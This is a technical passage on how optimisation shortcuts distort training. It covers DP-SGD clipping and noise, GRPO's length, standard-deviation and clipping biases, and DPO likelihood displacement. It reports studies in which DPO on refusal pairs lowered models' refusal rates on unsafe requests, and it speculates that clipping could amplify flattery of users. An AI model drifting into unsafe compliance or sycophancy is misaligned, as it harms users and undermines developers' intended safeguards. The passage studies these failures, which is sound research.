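Noise that adds no bias to the gradient can still raise a group's loss. Esipova and colleagues play down the noise because it adds no bias and its errors "tend to cancel out". This is reasonable for the parameters, where pushes in opposite directions offset each other on average, but the resulting changes in loss need not cancel. If a group's loss is at its lowest point and has curvature h, moving the parameter by 0.1 in either direction raises the loss by 0.005h. Their own expansion therefore contains a noise term that is positive whenever the group's total curvature is positive. The term grows with the curvature, so the same noise can do ten times as much damage to one group as to another. Later steps can undo some of the damage, but they also add fresh noise, which is why the general error bound includes a noise term.

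The repair makes the noise problem worse. Scaling shrinks the parcel question's gradient from 1 to 0.14 while the noise stays the same size, and raising the learning rate to compensate increases the noise term with the square of the rate. Esipova and colleagues measured much larger noise terms under scaling, but they took the better final accuracy as evidence that direction matters more. On the income data, the noise seems to have done almost no harm, since the repaired method matched non-private accuracy for both men and women. But on the rare digit, the method still lost 19 points. Some of that loss may come from gradients it still clipped, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of the noise.

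In more recent theory, noise also has a lasting effect. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on the training loss of a two-layer network. Part of the bound vanishes with training, but the rest remains, and it doubles if the noise doubles or if a class has half as many examples in a dataset of the same size. Lowering the clipping limit C does not reduce this remaining part at a given privacy level, because the gradients shrink along with the noise. The actual loss may be smaller than the bound, but in tests with small image classifiers at ε = 8, private training reduced accuracy much more on the most atypical images than on the most typical ones.

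Choosing the clipping limit C therefore trades one error against the other. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) derives the limit that minimises their combined squared error in a single step. This limit depends on the noise level and the lengths of the gradients, so if one group's gradients are much longer than another's, a limit that suits the whole dataset may suit that group badly. *Curvature-Aware Clipping* (2026) proposes easing the trade-off by changing the shape of the region to which gradients are clipped, which reduces the bias without adding noise. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) replaces the sharp cut-off with a smooth curve. This lowered losses in most of its comparisons but not for one simple income model, possibly because the curve also shrinks gradients that were already small.

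### From digits to language models

These experiments measured accuracy across groups. They did not test whether a model had acquired a tendency to act against its developers' intentions, so they bear on misalignment only by analogy. If clipping and noise can keep a model from fully learning a rare digit while it learns common digits well, similar errors might also keep it from fully learning a rarely trained habit, such as checking a customer's identity.

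Evidence from language models is somewhat closer to behaviour. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2, a small older model, on invented facts such as the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30 a fact had to appear 60 times per epoch, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of the facts, even those it had seen 900 times over 15 epochs. The clipping limit was fixed and only the noise varied, so the extra noise must account for the difference. The test used only five facts at each frequency, and the model might have learned more in a longer run.

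Ramesh and colleagues also tested VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with DP-SGD at ε = 2. When it wrote encyclopedia articles on scientific topics, the real articles supported 39.5% of its claims, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size. The figure for GPT-2 XL, which predates the articles, was 39.1%. VaultGemma and Gemma 3 differ in more than privacy, but a larger non-private model trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma scored 50.3%. The private models made false claims about what they had failed to learn, rather than just leaving it out.

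The effect on social bias is less consistent. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, compared the probabilities that VaultGemma and two non-private models gave to stereotyped sentences and their counterparts. VaultGemma favored the stereotypes less, but this improvement did not carry over reliably to the text it wrote, its answers to questions or its predictions about people from tabular data. Tenorio and colleagues also cite earlier work in which private fine-tuning amplified stereotypes by weakening the influence of examples that contradicted them. The effect of private training on a stereotype may therefore depend on whether the stereotype or its counterexamples are rarer in the data.

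## How do shortcuts in reinforcement learning bias language models?

DP-SGD distorts the gradient to protect privacy. Reinforcement learning algorithms for language models also distort it, usually through shortcuts that save computation or keep training stable. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) combines several of these shortcuts. The AI company DeepSeek published it in 2024 and used it to train its reasoning model R1.

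### The GRPO update

For each question, the model writes a group of G responses, and a program gives each response a reward R_i, typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages and then follows the gradient of J:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

J = average over questions of (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t min(w_{i,t} A_i, clip(w_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i)

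Here |o_i| is the length of response i in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. The ratio w_{i,t} is the current probability of the response's t-th token divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. It starts at 1 and changes as developers take several steps on the same batch of responses. The last part of the formula is ratio clipping, which ignores a token once its ratio has moved more than ε (often 0.2) in the direction that its advantage favours.

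Before the ratios have moved, an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient for one question would be

(1/G) Σ_i (R_i − b) Σ_t ∇ log π(o_{i,t})

where π is the policy and the baseline b does not depend on response i. GRPO's baseline does depend on it, since the group mean includes the response's own reward. This matters very little. The reward minus the group mean equals (G − 1)/G times the reward minus the mean of the other responses, and the mean of the others is a valid baseline. With eight responses, the average update is an eighth too short but points the right way. That leaves the two divisions, by length and by standard deviation, and the clipping.

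### Dividing by length

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the policy gradient weights every token by the full advantage, however long the response is. GRPO instead divides the advantage by the number of tokens in the response. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token is weighted −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token one. Correct answers gain more per token when they are short. Training therefore favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones.

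Dividing by length also causes the baseline to bias the gradient. Subtracting a baseline introduces no bias only if the gradients of the log-probabilities average zero, and they no longer do once each is divided by a different length. On average, the update for one question follows the gradient of the expected value of (R − b)/|o|, with the baseline b held fixed at the current success rate. Since b changes as the model learns, the updates do not in general maximise any single objective.

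Responses do not necessarily get longer overall. If long and short answers are equally likely to be correct, the upward push on short correct answers cancels the downward push on short wrong ones, and the same is true of long answers. The change in average length then depends on the data and the rest of the algorithm.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, measured the effect on a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They trained it on competition maths questions, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a version that omits both divisions. In both runs, responses got longer as the reward rose. After the reward began to level off, they kept getting longer under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five maths benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were much shorter than the GRPO model's, while its accuracy held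 up. The experiment removed both divisions at once, so it cannot prove that the length term alone was responsible, though that term would produce a difference in the wrong answers.

Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that the length term may partly explain the steady growth in response length that DeepSeek reported while training R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Many people took this growth as a sign of developing reasoning skills. The length term is unlikely to explain all of it, since responses also grew under Dr. GRPO.

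They found the same division in all five open-source implementations they checked of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. PPO's published objective doesn't include this division. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and dividing by it only rescales the step. This is a clear case of gradient misspecification, because the developers wrote down the right objective but their code followed a different gradient.

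*RL in Name Only?* (2025) attributes much of the growth in response length to training on incorrect responses. Fine-tuning on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than fine-tuning on correct ones alone. *λ-GRPO* (2025) instead attributes the growth to GRPO giving every token in a response the same advantage, but this cannot be the cause by itself, since the unbiased estimate also gives every token the same advantage. The paper treats Dr. GRPO as one heuristic among several and proposes token weights that the model learns. Learned weights would move the update away from the policy gradient again, unless they were all equal.

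The same division can also shorten responses. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a later variant, uses one ratio per response instead of one per token, and clips whole responses. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, changing only the loss function between runs. Its responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

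Their explanation involves the clipping limits, which let a response's ratio rise by 0.25% but fall by only 0.2%, following a common practice of giving increases more room. Training lowers the probability of wrong answers, so they reach their limit sooner than correct ones. With many wrong answers clipped out of the update, correct ones dominate it, and dividing by length favours the shorter correct answers.

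Liu, Yin and colleagues found that adding a dataset of harder maths questions to the training data also made responses longer, even under GSPO. Their remedy multiplies each response's term by its length, which cancels the division by length. It raised accuracy over GSPO by up to 6.9%, or about two more correct answers, on AIME 2024, a 30-question maths competition.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

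In a group of eight responses with a single success, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of 0.875/0.33 = 2.65. If four of the eight succeed, each success gets 0.5/0.5 = 1. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the two advantages would be 0.875 and 0.5. These figures use the standard deviation as defined in Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning*. Software that divides by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation gives advantages of 2.47 and 0.94. A group in which every response earns the same reward produces no update.

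Liu, Chen and colleagues say this division creates a difficulty bias, because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. In *SocialRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the division as harmless. They prove that the average gradient with the division equals the average gradient without it times a positive constant, plus a remainder that vanishes as the group grows. A different learning rate would undo the effect of the constant.

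The proof is correct for responses to a single prompt. But a real batch contains many prompts with different standard deviations. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the direction of each prompt's gradient but changes how much weight each prompt gets relative to the others, and no single learning rate can undo this for all of them.

With rewards of 0 and 1, one can work out the size of the effect. Let p be the model's success rate on a question. The policy gradient for that question is the gradient of p, and on average GRPO multiplies it by E[s]/(p(1 − p)), where E[s] is the expected standard deviation of the group's rewards. (This leaves out length and clipping.)

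| Success rate | Weight, groups of 8 | Weight, very large groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.86 | 2.00 |
| 2% | 2.57 | 7.14 |

In groups of eight, the harder question counts about 1.4 times as much as the easier one, a mild distortion. With very large groups, it counts 3.6 times as much. The imbalance between questions gets worse as groups grow, even though the remainder in the proof by Wang, Wang and colleagues shrinks.

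The weights matter when a parameter change helps on one question and hurts on another. Suppose a small change would raise the success rate on the 50% question by 0.12 percentage points and lower it on the 2% question by 0.10. The average reward would rise. But with groups of eight, GRPO weights the gain to 0.12 × 1.86 = 0.22 and the loss to 0.10 × 2.57 = 0.26, so its average update goes the other way. If the two questions don't conflict, the weights only affect how fast the model learns each.

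With very large groups, the updates follow the gradient of a fixed objective, the average of 2·arcsin(√p) over all questions, where p is the model's success rate on a question. A developer might prefer this objective to the average success rate because it puts more emphasis on questions the model almost always fails. But it puts just as much emphasis on questions the model almost always answers correctly, which is harder to justify.

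### Errors in the advantage that leave the average gradient alone

GRPO has also acquired a reputation for a bias that it does not have, at least in its gradient. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, consider tasks with several turns and a reward at each. At turn h, GRPO takes the total reward of the whole conversation and subtracts the average total for the group. The correct advantage would count only rewards from turn h onwards and subtract what the model could still expect to earn at that point. The difference is

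(rewards before turn h) + (expected reward from turn h onwards) − (expected reward from the start)

Mishra and colleagues call this a bias that grows linearly with h. But none of the three terms depends on what the model does at turn h, so they act as a baseline for that turn's update. By the one-line proof about baselines, they add zero to the average gradient, which is therefore correct even though the advantage estimate for a given conversation is wrong.

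Suppose a conversation with the help-desk model lasts three turns. On each turn the model either looks up the order, earning 10 points, or guesses, earning 8, with equal probability, so its expected total is 27. If it has already looked the order up twice, a third look-up gets an advantage of 20 + 10 − 27 = 3 and a guess gets 20 + 8 − 27 = 1. The correct advantages are 1 and −1, so both are too high by 2. Multiplying the advantages by 0.5 for a look-up and −0.5 for a guess gives gradient estimates of 1.5 and −0.5, which average to the true gradient, 0.5. With the correct advantages, both estimates would have been 0.5, so the error adds variance but no bias.

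The error averages zero over many conversations rather than growing linearly with the number of turns. As past rewards accumulate, the expected future reward falls at the same rate, from 27 points at the start to 9 before the last turn. The spread of the error does grow, roughly with the square root of the number of turns if rewards at different turns are independent.

Wang, Wang and colleagues reach the same view in their analysis of multi-turn training, and they derive the variance that a poor baseline adds. They therefore trained their dialogue models with PPO, which learns to predict the expected reward at each turn.

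Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise a different complaint in *CoRPO*, which applies when a judge grades answers on a scale. If three wrong answers get −2 and a fourth gets −1, the group mean is −1.75, so the fourth receives a positive advantage although it is also wrong. Their description is fair, but this is not an error in the gradient, because under an objective that ranks −1 above −2, training should favour the less bad answer. A developer who disagrees should change the grades. They also point out that the group mean is below the true average about half the time, which inflates the advantages in those groups, though they acknowledge that this evens out over all possible groups.

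Garg and colleagues' remedy sets a minimum for the baseline, so that an answer below a chosen grade never gets a positive advantage. When this minimum applies in every group, the baseline is constant and the average gradient doesn't change. When it applies in only some groups, the baseline depends on the response's own grade, and the remedy introduces its own bias, which they call protective. In their tests, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way to grade code was better at grading maths than one trained with GRPO, and training on maths likewise gave better results at grading code. The bias may well be useful, as some biases in the theory of SGD are.

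### What random rewards reveal

If a coin toss decides each reward, every policy earns the same on average, so the true gradient is zero. GRPO's advantages then average zero and are independent of the responses, so the average update stays zero even when they are divided by response length or by the standard deviation of the rewards. Clipping can make the average update nonzero, so random rewards are a good test for clipping bias.

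Suppose the coin tosses have raised a token's probability by more than 20% since the model wrote the batch. Clipping then discards updates that would raise it further and keeps those that would lower it. If the probability has instead fallen by more than 20%, clipping discards updates that would lower it further and keeps those that would raise it. Either can happen to a token that started at 10%. A token that started at 90% cannot rise by 20%, because that would take it to 108%, so clipping can discard only downward updates to it. On average, clipping therefore strengthens whatever the model was already likely to write.

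The clipping limit also restrains unlikely tokens when the reward is informative. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to about 1.2% before clipping stops it, however good the response was. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* gives this as the reason clipping makes it hard for a model to explore.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had pretrained heavily on maths, for 300 steps under five different rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where it had scored 49.4% before training.

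| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards achieved nearly three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Shao and colleagues looked for a habit that training might have amplified and found one in the model's use of Python. Before training, 65% of its solutions contained Python code, although the model couldn't run the code and only predicted the output. Its solutions were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28% without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions containing code to as much as 95.6%. Making the untrained model begin its answer with a sentence saying it would use Python raised its score by 15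 points.

Other models, including Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo, usually improved little or got worse under random rewards. The Python prompt cut one Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Whether an update that reinforces a model's existing habits helps or harms depends on what those habits are.

To test the explanation, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. In one, they deleted it from the code. In the other two, they made only one update per batch, so the ratios stayed at 1. None of these runs reproduced the rise in accuracy and Python use within 650 steps. However, when they repeated the unclipped runs with different random seeds, some improved and some declined by chance. In 2025 they left the exact mechanism to future work, but the version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at the ICML conference in 2026 gives clipping bias as the explanation.

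### Replies to the random-reward experiments

In *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues repeated the test with several algorithms on the same family of models. RLOO and REBEL, which follow the policy gradient more faithfully, left accuracy flat under random rewards and raised it under correct ones. PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably under random rewards. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another.

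This contrast does not establish a bias by itself. Even when the gradient averages zero, noise can change a model substantially in a single run and produce opposite results from two seeds. Only a change that recurs over many runs suggests that the algorithm is the cause. Oertell and colleagues provide better evidence from a problem without a language model, in which the policy chooses between two options with the same expected reward. GRPO drifted towards whichever option the starting policy already preferred, while REINFORCE did not.

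In other replies, researchers question whether the gains were real. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data included problems from the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark that could not have been in the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues had noticed something similar on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models. The inferior rewards changed accuracy there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

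The starting score is also open to doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better after training should at least outscore the untrained model with simple prompting. Measurements by Liu, Chen and colleagues support this. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with Alibaba's standard prompt template and 69.0% with no template. In another group's experiment, training on coin tosses raised its score from 49.4% to 70.8%. Leaving out the template therefore achieved nearly the same gain without training, although the two groups may have tested the model under slightly different conditions.

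These objections concern a different step from the clipping explanation, so they do little to weaken it. Clipping may explain why random rewards push a model towards its existing habits, while familiarity with Python, memorised problems and a poor prompt may explain why those habits raise the score. Consistent with this, *Mirage or Method?* finds that odd results such as gains from spurious rewards depend on how well the base model already handles the task, measured by whether any of several attempts succeeds.

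The more direct challenge is to the size of the clipping bias. *Checking the Checkers* also describes work which found that the bias was too small to carry a learning signal and that random rewards could improve models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise questions whether clipping provides a meaningful signal, and takes the conflicting results as a sign of how little anyone understands this kind of training. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the question remains open. The arithmetic and the two-option experiment seem to give good support for the direction of the bias, but not for its share of the 21.4 points.

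### When two programs disagree about the model

The mismatch between the software that generates responses and the software that computes gradients also affects GRPO. If the training software computes both probabilities in the ratio w, the ratio starts at 1 even when the two programs disagree. Small differences compound over a long response. If the training software gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 0.1% higher than the generating software did, the probability it gives the whole response is 2.7 times as high.

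Subtracting the group's mean reward removes much of the bias in simple cases. In the help-desk example of mismatched software, using the average reward of 8.8 as the baseline changes the average estimate from −0.4 to +0.48, close to the true gradient. When only two replies are possible, the estimate with this baseline always has the right sign, but this isn't guaranteed for a language model, which can give an enormous number of responses.

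Weighting each response by the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the model that sampled it would remove the bias. These weights can vary enormously for long responses, which would add variance to the gradient, and capping them would bring back some of the bias. Training on random rewards would not expose this mismatch, because advantages that average zero for every response produce no average update even when the probabilities are wrong.

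### Which of these tendencies are misaligned?

None of the models trained with GRPO on correct rewards deviated enough from the objective to count as gradient misalignment, as *A misalignment taxonomy* defines it. They got better at maths, which the objective rewarded, though training also had side effects.

The growing length of wrong answers comes closest to misaligned behaviour, though it is a minor failing. The developers neither wanted longer wrong answers nor rewarded them, and such answers waste computation and take more effort to check. The tendency comes from a term that is not in the policy gradient, and omitting the divisions reduced it without loss of accuracy.

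The reweighting of questions is harder to classify because the answer depends on which objective the developers chose. If they chose the average reward, the gradient is misspecified, because the reweighting departs from that average. If they wanted to emphasise hard questions and knew what the division did, they chose a different objective. The extra terms in multi-turn training favour no behaviour on average, so no label seems to fit them.

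No behaviour in the random-reward experiments could go against the objective, since every policy earned the same reward. But the results suggest how clipping might affect ordinary training, where it competes with a real reward. When Shao and colleagues rewarded correct answers, Python use rose sharply, then declined as the model got better at solving problems in plain language. In that case, the reward was strong enough to overcome any bias towards using Python.

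Clipping could strengthen habits that the reward has no bearing on. For example, a model may enter training with a strong tendency to flatter its users, and then learn maths from rewards that depend only on the final answer. Those rewards are nearly random with respect to flattery, so clipping could make the model flatter users more, just as it can narrow a model to one of several correct answers. These experiments measured accuracy, response length and the use of code, and did not test for this. If clipping does strengthen such habits, that would fit the definition of gradient misalignment better than any effect researchers have measured in GRPO so far.

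## How can a preference loss make the preferred answer less likely?

A loss that compares two answers can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. This happens in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular way to train language models on human preferences. Unlike GRPO, whose shortcuts distort the gradient of its stated objective, DPO follows the gradient of its loss correctly, apart from the usual sampling noise.

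### What the loss measures

In the older method, developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model by reinforcement learning. The second stage maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced both stages with one. They started from the policy that solves the second stage for a given reward r:

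π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Z then cancels, and the language model's own probabilities can take the place of a reward model. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss and its gradient are

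L = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))])

∇L = −β · w · (∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and the weight w is largest when the model ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues describe the update as making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities.

Suppose a customer asks the help-desk model to change a delivery address but fails the identity check. The model gives a polite refusal or a curt refusal with probability 0.30 each, and makes the change anyway with probability 0.40. Raters prefer the polite refusal to the curt one, and nobody asks them about the third reply. If training lowers the probability of the polite refusal to 0.20 and the curt one to 0.05, the polite refusal becomes four times as likely as the curt one. With β = 1, the loss falls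 from 0.69 to 0.22, but the probability of making the change rises from 0.40 to 0.75. The loss would have been the same if the polite refusal had risen to 0.60 and the curt one had fallen to 0.15.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can minimise the loss by driving the rejected answer's probability towards zero, whatever the preferred answer's probability. The logarithm also gives reductions more weight than equal increases. Lowering the rejected answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.05 widens the gap between the two log-probabilities by 0.69, while raising the preferred answer's from 0.30 to 0.35 widens it by only 0.15.

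### Why shared parameters matter

The preferred answer can become less likely because a real model's replies share parameters. If each reply had its own parameter, DPO would raise the preferred reply's, lower the rejected reply's and leave any others alone, so the preferred answer would always gain. Suppose instead that the help-desk model has only one parameter, θ, which sets how strongly it leans towards refusing. The polite refusal scores 3 for firmness, the curt one 7 and making the change 0, and each reply's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(θ × score). DPO can favour the polite refusal over the curt one only by lowering θ, which also makes both refusals less likely relative to making the change.

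| | Polite refusal | Curt refusal | Makes the change | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Separate parameters | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| One shared parameter | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.22 |

Further training with the shared parameter would take the loss towards zero and the model towards making the change every time.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive when this happens. Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After one small step,

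change in log π(y⁺) ≈ C (‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩)

change in log π(y⁻) ≈ C (⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖²)

where C is a positive number. The gap always widens, but the preferred answer becomes less likely if the dot product exceeds ‖g⁺‖². When θ has fallen to −0.1 in the example, the gradients are 0.78 and 4.78. Their product is 3.7 and the square of the first is only 0.6, so the polite refusal is losing probability. If ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ exceeds ‖g⁻‖² instead, both answers become more likely, which is a problem when the rejected one is unsafe. Yuan and colleagues saw both patterns when training models to summarise text.

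Asking raters about the third reply helps, but may not be enough. Suppose half the comparisons are between the polite refusal and the curt one, and half are between the polite refusal and making the change. The shared parameter then settles near −0.08, and the model makes the change about 50% of the time instead of 40%. If the second kind of comparison is twice as common as the first, this falls to about 26%. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves more generally that when the model can't represent the true reward, the result depends on how often each pair appears in the data, and DPO can reverse preferences or leave the policy worse than before, even with unlimited clean data.

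*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes another cause, called the squeezing effect. When training pushes one response down, the probability it loses goes mostly to whichever response was already most likely. For example, if four responses have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, each with its own parameter, one large step against the last raises the first to 0.87 and lowers the second to 0.09. The effect is worst when the rejected response was already unlikely, as it often is when another model or a person wrote it. Ren and Sutherland therefore first train the model to imitate both the rejected and the preferred answers, so that neither is very unlikely when DPO begins. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also proves that a DPO step can move probability to responses that nobody preferred, especially those that were already likely.

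Squeezing can be only part of the explanation. Where both answers continue the same text, such as at their first token, pushing one answer up and the other down has equal and opposite effects on all other tokens, so the squeezing cancels. Any loss of probability there must come from shared parameters.

### The refusal experiment

Several groups had noticed preferred answers becoming less likely, and attributed this to limited model capacity, long answers or the training before DPO. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave the first full account of the causes and consequences. They call the effect likelihood displacement, and describe it as benign if the probability moves to equally good answers and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

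To rule out the earlier explanations, each run of the experiment trained a model on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Training pair | Probability of preferred answer | Answers that gained |
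|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Included Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Included Yes and Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Included No and Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of Yes |

The last case is benign because the model still agrees. The other three are more worrying because training on two answers with similar meanings strengthened the opposite answer. Razin and colleagues explain this using the vectors a model assigns to tokens. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" cancels much of what they share, including their negative meaning. The update follows what is left, which can point towards "Yes".

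For longer answers, they derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score. It uses the hidden embeddings, the vectors that represent the text so far inside the model:

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of these vectors over the preferred and the rejected answer. In tests on UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, models were trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The preferred answers always lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and they gained probability in groups with low scores. The number of edits separating the two answers did not predict the effect.

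Their safety experiment used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. For each request, the model wrote two answers. A judge model preferred refusals to other answers, and a second model chose when both answers were refusals or neither was. More than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Training had no goal other than refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the result.

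Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the preferred answer also prevented the drop, but raised the refusal rate less. Razin and colleagues don't claim that the harm is universal, and they note that developers have used DPO successfully on many models. Their theory covers only the immediate effect of an update, not a whole training run.

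### Later evidence on DPO

The drop in probability is well established, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that discuss it. It is less clear whether the drop usually does harm. *Suan* (2026) found a pronounced drop when training Gemma-2 with DPO and a safety-focused variant, yet preference training still made models much better at resisting attempts to elicit harmful answers. However, when β was only 0.01, safety and quality both deteriorated under DPO.

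Researchers have proposed several fixes. *DPO-Shift* (2025) changes how much the rejected answer counts in the loss, *Displacement-Resistant Extensions* changes the divergence from which the loss is derived, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), an extra term rewarding the preferred answer largely suppressed the decline in its likelihood. But the paper also cites a comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correction for multiple tests. Preventing displacement may therefore matter for particular data, such as pairs of refusals, without improving models in general.

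It could be a mistake to stop training against rejected answers altogether. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that training against them may help DPO generalise better than only imitating good answers.

### Negative updates in GRPO

GRPO also lowers the probability of answers that score below their group's average. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this on small models solving maths problems, one update at a time. Some correct answers barely gained probability, and others lost it. The wrong answers in those groups were often nearly right. In one such answer, the model listed the odd primes below 30 but left out 29, and GRPO penalised the correct steps as much as the mistake.

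Ignoring all wrong answers usually raised the probability of correct ones much more, but cut one model's average accuracy on five maths tests from 41.1% to 39.8%. Reducing the penalty only on tokens that resembled the correct answers worked better, raising average accuracy 0.8 to 2.4 points above GRPO's. These gains are uncertain because some of the tests are short. The largest gain depends on one 40-question test, where five more correct answers raised accuracy from 35% to 47.5%.

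*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a more serious failure in models that used a search engine. Correct answers grew steadily less likely between steps 60 and 120 while the reward still rose. The decline then accelerated, the gradients exploded and training collapsed. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that found the same documents as a correct answer, so GRPO was penalising many good searches. A penalty on drops in probability stabilised training, which supports this explanation, though other researchers blame mismatched software or very unlikely wrong answers.

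These results could occur even with an unbiased gradient. GRPO's objective is the total probability of correct answers, which can rise while particular correct answers become less likely. A good search is penalized when it appears in a wrong answer and credited when it appears in a correct one. If the search makes success more likely, an unbiased gradient gives it more credit than penalty on average. *ANCORA* (2026) describes a "finite-sample distortion" in which GRPO pushes hard against the few wrong answers it has sampled instead of gently against all of them. Leaving aside GRPO's other distortions, this effect averages out over many samples, so it is variance rather than bias.

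GRPO also has a safeguard that DPO on a fixed dataset lacks. If probability moves to a bad reply, the model will start to produce that reply in training, and the reward can penalise it. A DPO dataset of paired refusals contains nothing that would penalise the help-desk model for this shift.

### Is the gradient misspecified?

How to classify the drop in refusals depends on what counts as the objective. If it is the DPO loss, the drop would be outer misalignment under *A misalignment taxonomy*, because the loss is a poor proxy for what the developers intended. It is not gradient misalignment as the paper defines it, because the gradient is correct and the loss falls as it should. It is not underfitting either, since the models did learn to widen the gap.

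But the developers may regard the loss only as a convenient way to maximise the reward that Rafailov and colleagues started from. Suppose the polite refusal deserves 10 points, the curt one 8 and making the change 0. At the start, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the shared parameter is +9.6, and the KL penalty adds nothing, so θ should rise. DPO lowers it. Measured against this objective, the update has the wrong sign, and the taxonomy's definition of gradient misalignment fits. (Reinforcement learning could make the same mistake if its reward model overrated the reply that nobody had compared.)

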